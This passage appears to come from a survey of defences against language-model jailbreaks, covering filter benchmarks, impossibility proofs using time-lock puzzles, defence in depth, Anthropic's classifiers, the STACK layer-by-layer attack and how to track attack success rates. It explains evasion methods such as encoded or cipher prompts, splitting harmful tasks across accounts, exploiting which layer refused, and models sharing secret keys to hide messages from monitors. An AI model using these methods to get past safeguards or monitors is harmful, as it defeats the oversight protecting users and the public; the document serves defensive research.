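| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 3–100% | 41 |
| o3 with instructions | 99% | 14% | 0–4% | 7 |

Xin and colleagues correctly conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. PromptGuard's results are weak evidence of useful detection, because a filter that blocks every harmless request will also catch every attack. The stronger evidence comes from o3, which let through at most 4% of attempts with any attack. It wrongly blocked 14% of the harmless requests, but these were deliberately on sensitive topics, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be much lower.

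The pass rate includes attempts that got past the filter but failed to get a harmful answer, so attack success rates were lower than the pass rates in the table. A few of the published figures also contradict each other. For one attack, the paper lists a 29% pass rate for PromptGuard even though the filter flagged 99% of the prompts, so the table leaves that figure out.

Another reason to doubt the Crescendo result is that all six filters flagged its prompts at almost the same rate as plain harmful requests. For example, OpenAI's filter flagged 76% of the Crescendo prompts and 77% of the plain requests, and InjecGuard flagged 46% and 47%. A gradual conversation should be harder to recognise than a direct request, so the Crescendo prompts may have barely disguised their goal.

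Most importantly, the attackers did not design their prompts to get past these filters. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their prompt injections to four other filters guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of the injections got through. Filters stop many jailbreaks that work on an unprotected model, but Xin and colleagues' results don't show how well filters would work against an attacker who knows about them.

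### Attacks that read like ordinary requests

Some input-side defences assume that a jailbreak contains unusual text, such as GCG's optimised strings. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails. They collected 100 fluently written jailbreaks, such as role play and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

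| Defence | What it does | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Swaps random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes part of the end and filters what remains | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masks 30% of the text, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt seven times and takes a vote | 16.0% |
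| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 11.5% |

The perplexity filter shows most clearly why these defences failed. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(token given the tokens before it) )

In an earlier study, nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. The fluent jailbreaks, by contrast, looked as probable as ordinary text, so the perplexity test flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. Pratap and colleagues report this as no detections in 3,000 records, but those records cover only 100 different prompts. The other defences failed for similar reasons. Swapping a few characters does not change what a story means, and a harmful request is still harmful after a faithful rewording.

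The small differences in the table do not give a reliable ranking. With the perplexity filter on, the attack success rate for Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5%. A filter that only passes or blocks prompts can't make a model more willing to comply, so the rise probably came from random variation in the answers or the judge. Random variation is a less likely explanation for the larger rise on Phi-4, from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. The altered characters may have made the text less like the examples the model had learned to refuse. Most of the variation came from differences between models. Without any defence, four of the six refused all 100 attacks, while Granite 4.1 complied with 56.

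The sixth defence was a monitor that read the whole conversation after every message. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 four-message conversations that split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of conversations, and the monitor missed 87.9% of the successful attacks. DeepSeek-R1 had refused every attack made in a single message, but the four-message attacks succeeded against it 75.7% of the time.

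The monitor also raised an alarm in 15.1% of the conversations where the attack did not succeed. Pratap and colleagues count these alarms as false positives, but the conversations appear to have been failed attacks, so many of the alarms may have been justified. Half of the runs used a simple keyword scorer, and the team had to choose its own rule for raising an alarm because the monitor's original paper did not specify one. That paper reported a 93% success rate on a different benchmark. The low detection rate shows that such a monitor can perform badly, but better scoring might improve it a good deal.

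The audit used Llama Guard 3, a classifier that reads answers, to judge which attacks succeeded, with human checks on a sample. Almost every success it counted was therefore an answer that Llama Guard 3 had flagged. The audit did not test output filters, but with the same instructions Llama Guard 3 could have served as one and withheld nearly all of these answers. The audit's figures would not include harmful answers that the classifier missed.

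The two studies are compatible because the best filter in the first was a capable model that judged a text's meaning, while most defences in the second relied on surface features. The audit's attackers did not adapt to the defences either, so its results probably overstate how well the defences work.

### A filter weaker than the model

A filter also fails when it can't interpret a text that the model can. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that the filter has to decide quickly from a shallow analysis while the model can reason about the same text at length. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that this gap can make reliable input filtering impossible.

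Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message so that locking it is quick but opening it takes a fixed amount of computation. In the classic version, the solver has to find:

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

Here n is the product of two large primes, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square a number t times in a row, and using more computers does not make this faster.

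The attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle, which then looks like a string of random digits. Programs that generate text use random digits to choose between possible words, so the attacker can use the puzzle's digits to generate a harmless-looking prompt. The model in the proof can recover the digits from the prompt, solve the puzzle in t steps, and carry out the hidden request. A filter limited to far fewer than t steps can't distinguish the puzzle from real random digits, and therefore can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

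The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that there are many possible innocent prompts for the attacker to imitate. It applies only to filters that do not read the model's internals, so it does not rule out probes. It also shows only that some model exists for which filtering fails. The model in the proof contains a special routine for recovering and opening puzzles, which no developer has a reason to build.

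The theorem rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but a particular model with a particular filter might still be safe. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes too far when it concludes that there will always be a way through any filter. An earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), defends the artificial example by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that looked contrived have later led to real attacks. That history is a good reason for caution, but it does not show how often a real filter will fail.

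The assumption about speed holds for real filters. The largest version of Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Attackers can exploit this gap with much simpler puzzles. Quanta Magazine reports an attack that hid requests in a letter-substitution cipher that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could decode but their filters could not.

Ball and colleagues measured how encoding 1,097 jailbreak prompts affected two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and between 66% and 88% under five encodings. ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain text and between 78% and 92% when encoded. These figures show only that the filters missed the encoded prompts. The team gave only two examples, both on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether a frontier model would answer such prompts.

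A developer could respond by making the filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that it would then make more sense to replace the untrusted model with the filter, and that someone would have to make the filter safe. This is less of a problem in practice because a developer can train one copy of a model to answer questions and another to judge them. Running the second copy on every message could still roughly double the computation required.

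A second theorem covers output filters and holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it assumes that nobody can recognise the harm by reading the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. An expert can recognise the harm in a usable recipe for a weapon, so the theorem has little relevance to that case.

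The 2025 version also covers a model that cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. No filter with realistic computing power can then detect their messages, even if the filter is much more powerful than the model. This concerns models that someone has tampered with or that work against their developers, rather than jailbreaks.

Recent AI discoveries have raised doubts about some cryptographic assumptions, but have not overturned the ones used here. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that claims of a break in RSA encryption, which also relies on products of two primes, were false. Anthropic had found a quantum attack on newer encryption standards, but it would take far too much computation to carry out. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) describes further unpublished findings that prompted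 official warnings, but also concludes that nobody has "cracked" encryption. If time-lock puzzles turned out to be easy to open, the proof would fail, but a small filter would still be unable to read many things that a large model can.

### Rules that no filter can apply perfectly

Some rules are impossible for any filter to enforce perfectly. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that could produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the rule is decidable. A rule is decidable if some program can always determine whether a given text breaks it.

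A rule that no program can decide has no perfect filter. If it had one, a program could decide whether a text breaks the rule by finding a prompt that could produce the text and checking the filter's verdict. Any filter for such a rule must also make infinitely many mistakes, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could correct them all and make the filter perfect.

A filter can always decide whether a text contains a phrase from a fixed list, but no filter can decide for every program whether it would ever do something harmful when run, because no program can predict the behaviour of every other program. However, the theorem puts no minimum on how often a filter is wrong in practice, and the filter's infinitely many mistakes could all be on texts that nobody will ever write. Real products also limit the length of an answer, so the number of possible outputs is finite. In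 principle, a table could hold the right verdict for each one, but it would be too large to build.

Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule about meaning or effects should state the error rate it tolerates and the use and attacker it assumes. They also conclude that, with agents, checking actions can be better than checking text. A monitor that checks every action before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions, such as deleting a file, even though no filter could predict from a program's text whether it would ever try to delete one.

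### Harmless parts of a harmful task

Task splitting would work even against a filter that judged every message correctly. If an attacker needs the answers to five questions that students and engineers ask every day, blocking any of them would affect many honest users. Lowering the filter's threshold doesn't help, because no single question is suspicious.

A filter that checks the whole conversation can sometimes detect the pattern, but the attacker can spread the questions over several conversations or accounts, or put some of them to another company's model, which the first company's filters don't cover. Amer and colleagues leave this kind of attack out of their proof, which treats a rule as a fixed set of forbidden texts. In a split task, none of the texts is forbidden, and the harm comes from how the attacker combines them.

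## Defence in depth: how layers combine

Refusal training, input filters and output filters each let some attacks through, so developers layer them, an approach called defence in depth. Engineers in other fields have long used it. A nuclear reactor, for example, has metal cladding around the fuel, a steel vessel around the core and a containment building around both, so if one barrier leaks, the others can still contain the radiation. James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, compared such safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cite defence in depth in their safety plans.

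### The arithmetic

Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, an attack that passes one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next, and the share that passes all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the same attacks pass all three layers, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. A developer who tests each layer separately would get the same three results in both cases, so separate tests can't show whether the system lets through one attack in a thousand or one in ten. The rule that covers both cases is:

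P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did)

A second layer is therefore worth as much as its catch rate on attacks that have already beaten the first.

Most real systems fall between the two extremes. In the table, some attacks pass every layer, and each layer also misses a random share of the remaining attacks, which brings its total miss rate to 10%.

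| Attacks that pass every layer | Let through by three layers | Let through by six layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If all three layers miss the same 1% of attacks, about ten times as many attacks succeed as would if the layers failed independently, and doubling the number of layers hardly helps. That 1% will probably grow, because attackers copy whatever works.

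### Why misses coincide

For two layers with the same miss rate p, whose misses have correlation ρ, the formula is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Most measurements of ρ between language models come from tasks unrelated to safety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had copies of the same model forecast events and found an error correlation of 0.68, which made ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. If two filters each missed 10% of attacks and their misses had the same correlation, about 7% of attacks would get past both, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

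Buying the second filter from a different company may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and attributes this partly to overlapping training data and similar training methods. These figures probably overstate the problem for filters, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once.

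Exam questions avoid that difficulty because the right answer can be known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same base architecture in a larger set of 349. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. The measure doesn't transfer directly to filters, which have only two possible outputs, but the finding gives a reason to doubt that replacing two weak filters with two strong ones will make their misses more independent.

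Layers can also miss the same attacks because of the input they receive. Two filters that each check only the latest message will both miss an attack that builds up over several messages, however differently their developers trained them. But filters that check for different things can catch attacks the other misses, as InjecGuard and Llama Guard could have done in the tests by Xin and colleagues.

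The most direct evidence on safeguards comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scored about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming with two text classifiers and a probe of the main model's internal activity. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger text classifier's than the smaller text classifier's did, even though all three had learned from much the same data. In this test, the probe's different kind of evidence therefore gave a more independent check than a second model reading the same text. Averaging the probe with the larger text classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers. The team chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges it used for testing, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

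### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the best-documented layered system, which places an input classifier and an output classifier around a Claude model that already has refusal training. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which content is allowed and which is not. A language model uses the rules to write harmful and harmless examples, programs translate, reword and disguise them, and the classifiers learn from the result. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and can stop it midway. Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block requests for coded answers that the output classifier could not read, so one layer compensates for a known weakness of the other.

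Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered them up to $15,000 for a single technique that got the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval about 3,200 to 7,400), and Anthropic paid out $95,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

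The prototype that achieved this strong result refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, too much for any product. A second version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was much more practical. On a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That small rise in refusals was for chemical weapons alone. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the false positive rate on the chat site was about 1.74%.

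In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent around 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had a borderline case. The four shared $55,000.

Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker without expertise would struggle to judge, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. Both points are fair, but several thousand hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak still prove little, since a similar amount of effort on another version produced one.

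### The 2026 versions

Later attackers exploited the gap between the input and output classifiers. They hid a request in scattered fragments that the input classifier passed, or had the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to an output classifier without access to the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. To reduce the compute required, they then built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. They later used a probe for the first stage.

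An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
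| Cascade | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries.

The saving in compute is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain. The exchange classifier seems more robust because it had two vulnerabilities, against 13 for the older design. If the two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. For the final system, one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the older design's 0.019. Both calculations treat queries as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

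Most of the fall in refusals came before the new architecture. Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the rate for the 2025 design in the table was already down to 0.073%.

A footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without the probe, though the bounty hunters had found none. Anthropic said on June 30, 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for its newer Fable 5, while experts continued to look for one.

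Miss rates combine differently in a cascade than in the three layers described earlier. If the first stage fails to flag 2% of attacks and the second clears 10% of those it receives, the cascade lets through 2% + (98% × 10%), or 11.8%, because an attack needs to fool only one stage. If both stages checked everything, either could block, and their misses were independent, only 0.2% of attacks would get through. The cascade misses more attacks but uses less computation and produces fewer false positives, since it blocks a harmless request only if both stages flag it. In Anthropic's final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the verdict on those exchanges combined both scores. An attack must also get past the main model's refusal training, which is a separate layer.

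### Attacking the layers one at a time

McKenzie and colleagues, from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a layered system from publicly available parts to see how such systems fail. The main model was the open-weight Qwen3-14B, with one filter on its input and another on its output. Their best filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model that they prompted with instructions and a few examples. It beat ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety filter that Google made from the same base model.

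They tested the system on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests with no innocent use. They set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless queries, far more than most products could tolerate, which favoured the defence. An existing attack that rewords requests persuasively succeeded on 0% of the requests. Their own method, STACK, which finds a way past each layer separately and then combines the results, succeeded on 71%.

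It worked so well partly because the attacker could see which layer had blocked each failed attempt. As a simplified example, suppose each of three layers lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed has to beat all three at once, which takes a million attempts on average if the layers are independent. An attacker who knows which layer blocked an attempt can beat them one at a time, in about 300 attempts, because the number needed for each layer is added rather than multiplied.

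In practice, the parts of the STACK attack interfere with one another. Against the model without filters, STACK did worse than the ordinary persuasion attack because the text used to get past the filters also distracted the model. The filters therefore gave some protection even when they failed to block the attack.

McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make all refusals look the same, whichever layer produced them. For example, when a filter blocks a request, the main model can write the refusal. Response times can also reveal which layer blocked a request, so they suggest running every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it. At the time, Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and attackers could infer this for GPT-5. McKenzie and colleagues found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking the components separately.

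This advice has drawbacks. Running every stage loses much of the saving from a cascade, and hiding the source of a refusal conflicts with openness towards honest users. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when a classifier has blocked a request and sent it to another model. This helps users understand why an answer is weaker, but it also gives attackers feedback.

Hiding which layer refused would not stop every attack of this kind. The team developed a version of STACK on a substitute system and transferred it to the real target, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. That figure slightly overstates the attack's success, because the researchers saved time by checking which candidates worked on the target's individual filters. They also expect the transferred attack to fail against output filters that check the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's do. To make transfer harder, they recommend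 that developers keep their filters, and closely related ones, out of public releases and moderation services, and train them on private data. This should also make the filters less likely to miss the same things as any system an attacker can practise on.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), a plain-language summary of the study, acknowledges that commercial systems use larger models and better-trained filters, and that the tests covered only English requests about weapons. The 71% attack success rate is therefore not an estimate for any product. The more general finding is that the rate rose from 0% to 71% on an unchanged system, which shows that a layered defence can look perfect until somebody designs an attack for its layers.

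The study and Anthropic's work differ on whether the output filter should see the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues hid the prompt from their output filter so that text that fooled the input filter could not also fool the output filter. Cunningham and colleagues gave their classifier both sides of the conversation, because an answer in coded language makes sense only alongside its prompt. Seeing the prompt makes an output filter more effective on its own but exposes it to the same text as the input filter. A developer could run both kinds of output filter, at extra cost.

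### Layers that do not read prompts

Rewording a request can fool a filter without changing who owns the account or what an agent has permission to do. Safeguards that rely on facts like these are likely to fail for different reasons than filters do, so they are worth adding even when they are crude.

Verified access is one example. Anthropic blocks legitimate professional security work on Fable 5, such as developing exploits, until it can better limit access to "known good actors". In biology, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life-science professionals access to its Mythos-class models and has enrolled its first participants. Verification lets a developer keep strict filters for the public while giving the capability to verified users who need it. This safeguard fails if a verified user has bad intentions or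 loses control of the account.

Account bans limit how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a classifier flags every failure, and the company closes an account after 20 flags. The attacker has about a 2% chance of succeeding before losing the account, and would need about 50 accounts on average. That might not stop a well-funded group, but it makes automated searches with hundreds or thousands of queries much harder.

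Several flags are also better evidence of misuse than one. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests would get an average of 0.5 flags, so 20 would be very unlikely to occur by accident. But someone whose legitimate work is close to the forbidden subject, such as a toxicologist, could get 20 flags in a day, which is a good reason to combine bans with verification or human review.

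Monitoring across many requests can reveal a task split between them, but it requires the company to keep some record of past conversations. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that business customers with sensitive information objected to Anthropic's retention rules for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the company's response, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with the option of keeping the retained data on cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. OpenAI had announced a system in August for monitoring without retaining prompts and answers.

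These arrangements address a real privacy objection, but they may weaken investigations. A company that learns of a new attack can search old conversations for earlier uses only if those conversations still exist and the company can access them.

For agents, the most dependable layer may be a limit on what they can do. This applies the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. In the earlier example of prompt injection, a planted email made an assistant forward contracts to a stranger. If the assistant could read and summarise mail but not send it, the planted instruction could still fool the model, but the assistant could not forward the contracts. A looser rule would let the assistant write to the user's existing contacts but require approval before it writes to anyone else.

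Such rules can work perfectly within their scope, as Amer and colleagues showed for bans on specific actions. This is possible because a program outside the model can check an address or a file operation without interpreting language. But permissions make agents less useful. An assistant that has to ask before every message saves little time, and users who see many requests for approval may stop reading them. Permissions also don't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon.

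### Cost, false positives and false confidence

Expense is now a much weaker reason not to layer defences, at least for large developers. The extra computation required by Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% in a year. Much of that reduction came from using probes, but a company that builds products on another firm's model can't add its own probes and may have to pay for separate filters.

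Independence between layers helps stop attacks, but it also makes false positives harder to avoid. Three layers that each block 1% of harmless requests block 3% in total if they all block different requests, but only 1% if they block the same ones. A developer can require two layers to agree before blocking, as a cascade does, but then an attack only has to get past one of them. Alternatively, the developer can make each layer's threshold less strict, which lets more attacks through that layer.

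Averages also don't show which users are most affected. The 2025 classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and the 2026 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Few of a chat site's users are chemists, so the overall rate could be 0.05% even if the rate for chemists were much higher.

False confidence is a more serious danger, since a list of five safeguards sounds reassuring even if they share a weakness. A calculation by Sharma and colleagues shows how easy it is to assume independence in such reasoning. They modelled a dangerous scientific project as a series of steps and, based on their best attacker's results, assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. For ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration and say it assumes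 the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak would violate that assumption, because a technique that works at one step tends to work at the others.

A layer can also fail for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. During the 2025 bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Investigation showed that the output classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a software fault sent users up to 128 more tokens after each flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the fault.

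The objection is a reason to avoid claiming a level of protection that nobody has measured on the whole system, but it is not a good reason to use fewer layers. Sharma's classifiers and McKenzie's filters both stopped nearly all the attacks not designed to defeat them, and most attackers use copied methods.

### Measuring what a layer adds

A tester can find out what a layer contributes by switching it off and running the same attacks again, which researchers call ablation. Sharma and colleagues did the reverse, adding layers one at a time and replaying a sample of prompts from their bounty programme.

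| Layers in place | Attack success rate | Share of remaining successes the new layer stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | 16% | |
| Refusal training added | 14% | 13% |
| Input classifier added | 2% | 86% |
| Output classifier added | 0.5% | 75% |

The output classifier lowered the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, but it stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else. Its measured reduction would probably have been much larger if Sharma and colleagues had added it before the input classifier. The 16% in the first row is low for a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues think the attackers had changed their requests so much to avoid the classifiers that the answers no longer contained what they wanted. The reductions in the table do not include this benefit of the layers.

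Removing one layer at a time to measure its contribution can mislead when two layers catch many of the same attacks. In this invented example, filters A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, and 90 of those are missed by both. Filter C misses 400, but its misses are unrelated to those of A and B.

| Filters switched on | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 36 |
| B and C | 40 |
| A and C | 40 |
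| A and B | 90 |
| C alone | 400 |

Removing A or B alone lets through only four more attacks, while removing C, the weakest filter, lets through 54 more. A developer could conclude from this that neither A nor B is worth keeping and remove both, which would let through 400 attacks. The tester therefore has to remove layers in pairs as well as one at a time.

Testers can reduce the number of runs by having every layer check every attack in a test environment, even after an earlier layer has blocked it, and recording all the results. They can then work out the result for any combination of filters without running the attacks again, and see which attacks several layers miss. Running harmless requests through the same set-up shows how many false positives each layer produces, and how many of those only that layer produces.

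A large limitation of replayed attacks is that they do not adapt. On ClearHarm, the persuasion attack succeeded against the bare model but never against the filtered one, so a tester who ran an ablation with that attack alone would conclude that the filters stop everything. STACK had a 71% success rate against the filtered system, still below the persuasion attack's rate on the bare model. The filters' real contribution was only the difference between those two rates. A fair measurement gives attackers time to work on each configuration separately, with the same budget and the same knowledge of the remaining layers. The tester should compare the best attack on each configuration and record how many hours it took to find, because a layer that barely changes the final rate may still double the attacker's work.

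## Tracking resistance over time

An attack success rate describes one system on one date. Developers release new models and retrain their filters every few months, and attackers keep finding new methods, so the rate soon goes out of date. To find out whether a developer's systems are getting harder to break, testers have to repeat the measurement on each release and keep enough of it unchanged to compare the results.

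### What to track

In every round of testing, a fixed suite uses the same goals, attacks, attempt budget and judge, and the tester reports a success rate for each attack family. Its main use is to catch regressions, where an attack that had stopped working works again. A refreshed suite replaces its attacks with recent ones at regular intervals, so it measures how well a system resists current methods. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company did both for GPT-6 Astra, rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and adding new rounds of automated attacks.

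Two other measures don't need a suite. Testers can record how many hours an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, and how long the developer takes to fix a reported attack. An average time to fix can mislead if it leaves out reports that are still open. Suppose a developer fixes eight of ten reported attacks in five days each and ignores the two hardest. Its average is five days, but would have been longer if it had eventually fixed all ten. The share of reports fixed within 30 days, here 80%, avoids this problem.

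### When fixed and refreshed suites disagree

In this invented example, a tester puts together a new edition of a suite in January, May and September, using attacks that have recently appeared. A developer releases model A in January, B in May and C in September. The table gives each model's attack success rate on every edition.

| Model | January edition | May edition | September edition |
|---|---|---|---|
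| A | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| B | 6% | 15% | 27% |
| C | 2% | 9% | 18% |

A tester who keeps using the January edition and one who always runs the newest edition on the newest model both correctly see different trends: the first sees the rate fall from 12% to 2%, and the second sees it rise from 12% to 15% and then 18%. Newer models do better against the same attacks, as every column shows. But the attacks have also improved, since model A's rate triples across its row although nobody has changed the model. The attacks improved faster than the defences, so an attacker with up-to-date methods had a better chance against the newest model in September than in January.

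To link the editions without filling in the whole table, the tester can run the outgoing model on the incoming edition. On the May edition, B's rate is 15/24 of A's, or 0.63. On the September edition, C's rate is 18/27 of B's, or 0.67. Multiplying the two shows that C lets through about 42% as many attacks as A. Statisticians link price indices in the same way when the basket of goods changes. The result is approximate, since comparing C with A directly on the September edition would have given 50%. The January edition alone gives 17%, which overstates C's resistance if its developer spent the intervening months training against those attacks.

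Linking works best when the old model is in exactly the form customers used. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes scores for several earlier models, but these come from recent versions of those models, so they can differ from the scores published at launch.

The way testers collect attacks can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models are equally resistant, each falling to 10% of possible attacks, but mostly different ones. If the tester builds a suite from attacks that beat the old model, those attacks will succeed 100% of the time against the old model and about 10% of the time against the new one. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for Astra has some of this bias, because attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that it therefore expects lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier post, OpenAI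 reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI collected those tests in a similar way, part of the gap comes from the selection.

Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This reduces the risk that Astra had simply learned the attacks, but it doesn't remove the selection effect. Astra's improvement against adaptive attackers, which could change their approach during a conversation, is better evidence. OpenAI had kept those attackers out of training too.

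### How many trials it takes to see a change

Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 2% and its successor's is 1%. To detect the difference, a tester needs roughly this many trials on each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 2% and 1%:

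n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The tester would then expect about 46 successes on the old model and 23 on the new one. With only 200 trials on each model, the tester would expect four and two, and chance could easily reverse which model had more.

Improvements become harder to measure as systems get better. Detecting a fall in attack success rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 trials per model, while detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,500. The MLCommons suite described earlier has 264 goals, so one attempt per goal gives 264 trials for each attack. That is nearly enough to detect a fall from 10% to 4% but far too few to detect a fall from 2% to 1%.

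The tester needs even more trials when goals are similar or the judge makes errors. If the goals come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the 2,300 trials become about 4,400. If the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the measured rates would be about 2.8% and 1.9% instead of 2% and 1%. The tester would then need about 4,500 trials, even if the goals were independent. Running the same goals on both models usually reduces the number of trials needed, because some goals are easy or hard for both models and a paired comparison removes that variation.

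A tester who tracks many families will also see changes that aren't real. With twelve independent families and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 46% chance that at least one appears to have changed when none has. An apparent change in one family is a good reason to run more trials on it before reporting it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that similarly continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise.

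### The UK institute's record of expert hours

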